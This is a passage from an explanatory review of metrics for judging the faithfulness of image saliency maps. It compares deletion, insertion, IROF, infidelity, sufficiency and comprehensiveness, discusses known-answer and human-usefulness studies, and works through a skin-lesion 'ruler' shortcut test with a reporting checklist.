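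Hedström and colleagues say explicitly that the procedure tests reliability, not validity. In their results, for example, Sparseness scored 0.64 on ImageNet, well above Faithfulness Correlation, although it is computed from the saliency map alone, without the class score.

### Transparent models

Chan and colleagues suggest testing metrics on models simple enough for researchers to read off the true explanation. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) does this for images with a regression decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. An algorithm turns each image's path through the tree into a saliency map. According to the study, this explanation is exact, so a metric should give it a perfect score, and any shortfall is the metric's error.

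This is the most complete answer any of the tests provides, but the argument needs a qualification. In the earlier example of a car that the network recognises from either wheel, even the most sensible map had a Deletion Correlation of only 0.58. Where features overlap or interact, one number per pixel may not be enough to describe the model exactly, and then no map can score perfectly. A shortfall would show that the metric and the map define importance differently, which is less serious than an error.

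The result is also hard to transfer to photographs and neural networks. The tree's maps look odd beside ordinary saliency maps, which the study attributes to convolutional networks detecting local patterns while decision trees detect global ones. A metric might work better or worse on a network than it does on the tree.

### Mosaics of photographs

Tests with composed images leave the neural network and most of the natural content unchanged. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* joins four photographs into a square. Two show the class to be explained, such as a tabby cat, and two show other classes, such as a sports car. The evidence for "tabby" should therefore lie in the two cat photographs. The study scores a map by its precision, the share of its positive saliency that falls on those two photographs. A map with a positive saliency of 30 on the cats and 10 on the cars has a precision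 of 0.75, and a uniform map has a precision of 0.5.

The scores were largely as expected in two cases chosen in advance. Precision was high for cats and sports cars and much lower for two breeds of mountain dog with similar markings, whose photographs the network can hardly tell apart. On 10,000 mosaics drawn from all the ImageNet classes, precision was in between. The rankings were also fairly consistent from mosaic to mosaic. With ResNet-50, Krippendorff's alpha for precision was 0.88 on cats and cars and 0.71 on ImageNet, far above the highest value of 0.48 for the removal metrics on CIFAR-10. With VGG-11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

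But the study points out that a map marking a single pixel on one of the cats would get perfect precision and show the viewer almost nothing. The mosaic shows which photograph holds the evidence, but not which part of it the network used. A low score is also ambiguous, because the map may be wrong or the network may have responded to something in the other photographs. The study therefore interprets the scores together with the network's accuracy.

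The mosaics are made of natural photographs, so they are closer to ordinary use than decision trees or sentences. However, they are still unusual inputs for a network trained on images with one main object. A saliency method that can distinguish a cat from a car may also be poor at distinguishing a junco's head from its wing.

The study uses mosaics to judge saliency methods. It doesn't use them to test IROF or any other removal metric, but they would suit that purpose too. An evaluator could take a map that marks the cats, swap its quarters so that the same pattern lies on the cars, and score both versions. The two maps have the same values and nearly the same shape, so smoothness can't explain a difference in their scores. If the network confidently classifies the mosaics as "tabby", the original map is almost certainly the better one, and a removal metric that often gives the swapped version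 a better score fails the test.

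## Choosing among metrics that measure different things

Two metrics could both score the map on the cats above its swapped copy and still rank Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in opposite orders. One metric may be inaccurate, or the two may measure different properties. Researchers can improve an inaccurate metric, but if both are accurate, an evaluator has to decide which property matters.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that established metrics differ mainly in what an explanation is assumed to mean. A bright patch on a junco's head could mean that the class score would fall without the head, that the head alone would be enough for a high score, or that removing the head would lower the score by a certain amount. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

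### The three parts of a metric

In the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues, a metric consists of:

1. a set of comparisons, which are altered versions of the input;
2. a rule for judging the model's response to each altered input;
3. a rule for combining the judgements into one score, usually an average or a correlation.

They apply it to eight metrics, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let $f(x)$ be the class score, $\phi$ the explanation's values, $R$ the features it marks as important, $x_R$ the input with only those features left, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them. Then

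$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = f(x)-f(x_R), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})$$

To compute infidelity, the evaluator subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the drop in the model's score with $\phi^\top I$, the drop predicted from the explanation. The metric is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. Lower is also better for sufficiency, which measures how much the score drops when only the marked features are kept. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better.

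### Three metrics, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four features to prove that these metrics can contradict each other. The model's scores, divided by 20 so that they can serve as probabilities, are 1 with all features present, 0.05 with only features 1 and 2, 0.30 with only 3 and 4, 0.35 with only 2 and 3, and 0.25 with only 1 and 4. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, respectively.

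The table compares three explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest values, and infidelity uses the four single removals.

| Explanation | Values for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
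| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank B and C in opposite orders. B does better on sufficiency because its top two features, 2 and 3, give a score of 0.35 on their own, while C's top two, 3 and 4, give only 0.30. C does better on comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves a score of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for B. Sampling noise can't explain the reversal, since every score is exact.

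Infidelity also depends on the scale of the map's values. Multiplying A's values by ten keeps their order but raises its infidelity from 0 to 8.0. This penalty is fair if the values are supposed to predict changes in the class score, but not if they come from a Grad-CAM map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because those values were never in units of the score.

### Where DAUC, IAUC, IROF and DC fit

Shanklin and colleagues fit AOPC and the original deletion and insertion metrics into their scheme. They do not discuss IROF, DC or its non-cumulative variant DC-NC, so the rows with an asterisk extend their scheme.

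| Metric | Comparisons | Judgement | Combination | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAUC | Top-ranked pixels blacked out, step by step | Remaining class score | Average | The score depends on these pixels |
| IAUC | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | Class score reached | Average | These pixels support a high score |
| IROF* | Top-ranked segments filled with the mean colour | Fall as a share of the original score | Average | The score depends on these segments |
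| DC-NC* | One cell blacked out at a time | Fall in score, paired with the cell's saliency | Correlation | Saliency follows the size of each cell's effect |
| DC* | Each masked image and the one before it | Fall between them, paired with the saliency of the newly masked cell | Correlation | Saliency follows the size of each further fall |

IROF and DAUC test the same kind of claim. For a single image, dividing by the original score doesn't change which map scores best, so the two metrics differ mainly in the regions they remove and the colour that replaces them. IROF and IAUC can disagree even if both work perfectly, for the same reason that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can.

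Gomez and colleagues divide the DAUC curve by its highest score instead. If removing a region raises the score, this divisor can differ between two maps of the same image, and the normalisation can then change their ranking.

The scheme of Shanklin and colleagues allows each judgement to use only the original score and the score of one altered input. DC does not fit because it compares two altered images. DC-NC does fit, as a version of their faithfulness correlation in which each removed set contains one cell. Shanklin and colleagues also leave out ROAR because it retrains the model.

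### Measurement error or different claims?

Shanklin and colleagues suggest that metrics may disagree because researchers have different ideas of what faithfulness is, because they share an idea but test different claims, or because they test the same claim with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues think the difference in claims is probably the main source. All eight metrics evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on altered inputs, and the scheme reproduces each metric's ranking exactly.

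The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because the scheme includes only metrics that judge explanations in this way. The second part doesn't rule out error either, since a badly designed test can also have an exact formula. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement for removed features could be either a different claim or an error, depending on the setting.

There is good evidence that metrics disagree both because they measure different things and because of measurement error. The four-feature example proves that they can disagree without any error. But in Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the MoRF and LeRF rankings agreed much better once imputation replaced the mean colour as the fill for removed pixels. Changing the fill did not change what the two removal orders were meant to measure, so much of the earlier disagreement probably came from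 the fill.

### One notion of faithfulness or many?

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concludes that some of the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness for neural networks while the ground truth remains an open question. This is sensible advice about how to word claims. But evaluators who abandoned the metrics entirely would have to judge maps by their appearance, which doesn't show whether the network used the marked region.

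Better tests might settle some of the disagreements, but they can't remove a conflict like the one between B and C, where there is no error to correct. Work on imputation and retraining offers some hope of better tests, since the CIFAR-10 result was encouraging, but the results on the larger photographs of Food-101 were much less so.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right metric depends on what the explanation is for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) similarly designs metrics around a user's question, such as why a network chose "sports car" rather than "convertible". A good map for that question would leave out the wheels, which both classes share. Ordinary deletion tracks only the "sports car" score, so it might penalise the map for omitting the wheels.

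This view seems the most convincing of the three, because the four-feature example leaves no neutral way to choose a winner. But if several metrics are legitimate, a developer can pick the one that gives their method the best score and afterwards describe a suitable use to justify the choice.

### What would stop a developer from choosing a flattering metric?

Shanklin and colleagues require the choice of metric to be justified by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. They test this on credit refusals, for which US lenders must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley values, which split the score difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the input features.

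The choice of reference depends partly on the setting. Loan applicants need to know why the lender refused them instead of approving them, so a profile close to the approval threshold makes more sense as a reference than an excellent one.

It doesn't settle how to divide joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would omit both. But an applicant who fixed just one of them would remove the full 4, more than by fixing the late payments or the inquiries. Shanklin and colleagues find reasons for and against the Shapley ranking here.

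The intended use of a saliency map therefore narrows the choice of metric, but a developer can still argue for the one that favours their method. Requiring a written justification is not enough, because the developer can write it after seeing the scores. It would be safer to fix the claim, the metric and its settings before computing any scores, preferably with someone who has no stake in the method. The evaluator should also publish the results of the plausible alternatives. Developers can test their justification by asking whether they would have given the same one if a rival method had scored higher.

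### Do the scores predict usefulness to people?

One could also choose the metric whose scores best predict how much a map helps people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay users to accept or reject a network's labels for photographs from ImageNet or Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Every user saw the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation.

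On ImageNet, users were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM maps, 72.4% with no explanation, and 76.1% with three similar training images. On dogs, they were right 60.6% of the time with Grad-CAM and 61.7% with no explanation. In a smaller test, five machine learning experts with Grad-CAM reached 68.0%, and six with similar training images reached 76.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues then correlated users' accuracy with three automatic scores on 150 correctly classified images per dataset. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dog dataset and for a second saliency method on both datasets.

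However, all three scores measure localisation, such as whether the map's highest point falls on the labelled object, so the study gives no direct evidence about deletion, insertion or IROF. Some image-explanation pairs also had only two viewers, which makes their accuracy figures noisy and would weaken any correlation.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) did test deletion. They showed 1,150 participants images with a network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. Participants then predicted the network's output on new images without maps. One network told huskies from wolves by the background, another classified leaves, and a third often confused two species of fox from ImageNet. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to a group that never saw maps, averaged over three sessions.

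| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Deletion scores were poor predictors of usefulness. Colin and colleagues describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had among the best deletion scores. But the study compared only six methods on each task. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

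Newer studies often collect opinions instead of measuring performance. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, gathered about 633,000 ratings from 24 people for 20 explanation methods. One question measured plausibility by asking whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the class. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave sufficient information to understand a decision. This perceived sufficiency is different from what the sufficiency metric measures.

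*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automatic metrics agreed only weakly with human ratings, and that combining several metrics did not reliably improve the agreement. It examined counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction, so the result may not apply to saliency maps.

### Why a weak correlation does not refute a metric

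A saliency map's faithfulness depends on the map and the network, while its usefulness also depends on the person, the task and how easy the map is to read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a common mistake to treat an evaluation of one as an evaluation of the other.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a faithful map can fail to help because it shows where the network's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is. If two fox species differ in ear shape, a viewer can't learn from a bright patch on the ear which shape the network associates with which species. In their data, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

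Information that doesn't describe the network's reasoning can also help people. Nguyen and colleagues gave some participants a map of the most prominent object, computed without the classifier. These participants scored 72.1% on ImageNet, almost the same as those given Grad-CAM maps. If people do a task about as well with such a map as with Grad-CAM, their scores can't show which maps are faithful.

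The husky task is a more serious challenge to deletion, because participants had to find out what the network relied on. A faithful map should help with that if people can read it. The poor match could mean that deletion gives high scores to the wrong maps, or to accurate maps that are too grainy for people to interpret. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Gomez and colleagues say that all the metrics they discuss still need testing against a user experiment. It would show which scores predict usefulness for a given task, but testing faithfulness would still require known-answer tests.

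Some researchers now replace the human participants with language models to save money. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict the network's output without using the explanations, in which case their success is weak evidence about the explanations' quality.

### A worked choice: the ruler beside the lesion

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its skin cancer classifier relies on the rulers in some photographs. It can test this without a saliency map, by editing out the rulers and measuring how the score for "malignant" changes. Maps are more useful for finding cues that nobody suspects, so the hospital needs to know whether a saliency method would show a cue like the ruler.

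Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers that suits this question. They plant a known shortcut in the data, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the explanations rank it highly. The same protocol could also work for skin photographs.

1. Add rulers to the training photographs of malignant lesions only, and train a copy of the classifier.
2. Add rulers to test photographs of benign lesions. If the score for "malignant" rises much more than it does after adding a plain strip of the same size, the copy has learned the shortcut.
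3. Compute maps for these photographs and check which saliency methods mark the ruler.
4. Check whether the removal metric prefers those maps, then use the best method and the same settings on the hospital's own classifier.

Comprehensiveness, deletion or IROF fits better than sufficiency here, because the claim to test is that the network's score depends on the marked region. A network might call a lesion malignant only if it detects both a dark patch and a ruler. The ruler alone would then give a low malignancy score, so sufficiency would penalise a map that marked only the ruler, even though removing the ruler would change the diagnosis.

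Step 2 uses benign lesions because the network's reliance on the ruler shows only when the lesion itself looks harmless. If either an irregular lesion or a ruler is enough for the network to predict malignancy, removing the ruler from a photograph of an irregular lesion does not change the prediction.

A reasonable main score would be the fall in log-odds after removing the top-ranked 5% of the image. Log-odds avoid the compression of probabilities near 1, and removing only 5% suits a small object such as a ruler. Skin is fairly uniform, so filling the removed area from its surroundings should look more natural than filling it with black. The evaluator should repeat the test with a second fill and with 2% and 10% removed.

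Three controls would make the result easier to interpret. First, removing regions of the same size and shape in random order shows how much damage any removal does. Second, an edge map is essential because a ruler's tick marks have sharp edges, so a method could mark them without using the network. The third control is a classifier trained with rulers in both classes. If the editing test confirms that this classifier ignores rulers, a method that still marks them is responding to the image and not to the classifier.

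Grad-CAM did best at exposing the background in the husky task, but snow covers much more of a photograph than a ruler does. One cell of Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid could contain both the ruler and the edge of the lesion, so the hospital should also test a method with finer maps.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. They do not present it as a standard agreed by the field. The right-hand column applies the checklist to the ruler test.

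| Item | What to report | In the ruler test |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | Architecture, training photographs, log-odds of "malignant" |
| R2 | Features and display | Number of segments, treatment of negative values, colour scaling |
| R3 | Baseline | The reference image, if the method is Integrated Gradients |
| R4 | Meaning of an absent feature | How the saliency method hides or replaces a region |
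| R5 | Path or sampling design | Integration steps, or the number and size of random masks |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied | For example, whether the values sum to the difference in score |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Samples, random seeds, variation between runs |
| R8 | Sanity checks | Similarity of the maps after randomising the weights |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Fall in log-odds, and change in the map under slight noise |
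| R10 | Known failure modes | Sharp edges on rulers, interaction between ruler and lesion |

The checklist mostly covers how a study produced its maps, and it needs more detail on the metric. A developer can meet R9 by reporting a single faithfulness metric, so they could choose the most flattering one. Elsewhere, though, Sarpong and Commey advise evaluators to use several different metrics and report where the results conflict.

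Their example for an image classifier gives an insertion score of 0.74, but it doesn't give the score for a random order or describe the background on which the evaluator restored the pixels, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. For the ruler test, R9 should therefore also include the removal order, the size of the regions, the fill, the share removed, the number of photographs, and the scores of all three controls. It should state which metric the hospital chose in advance and give the results for the others.
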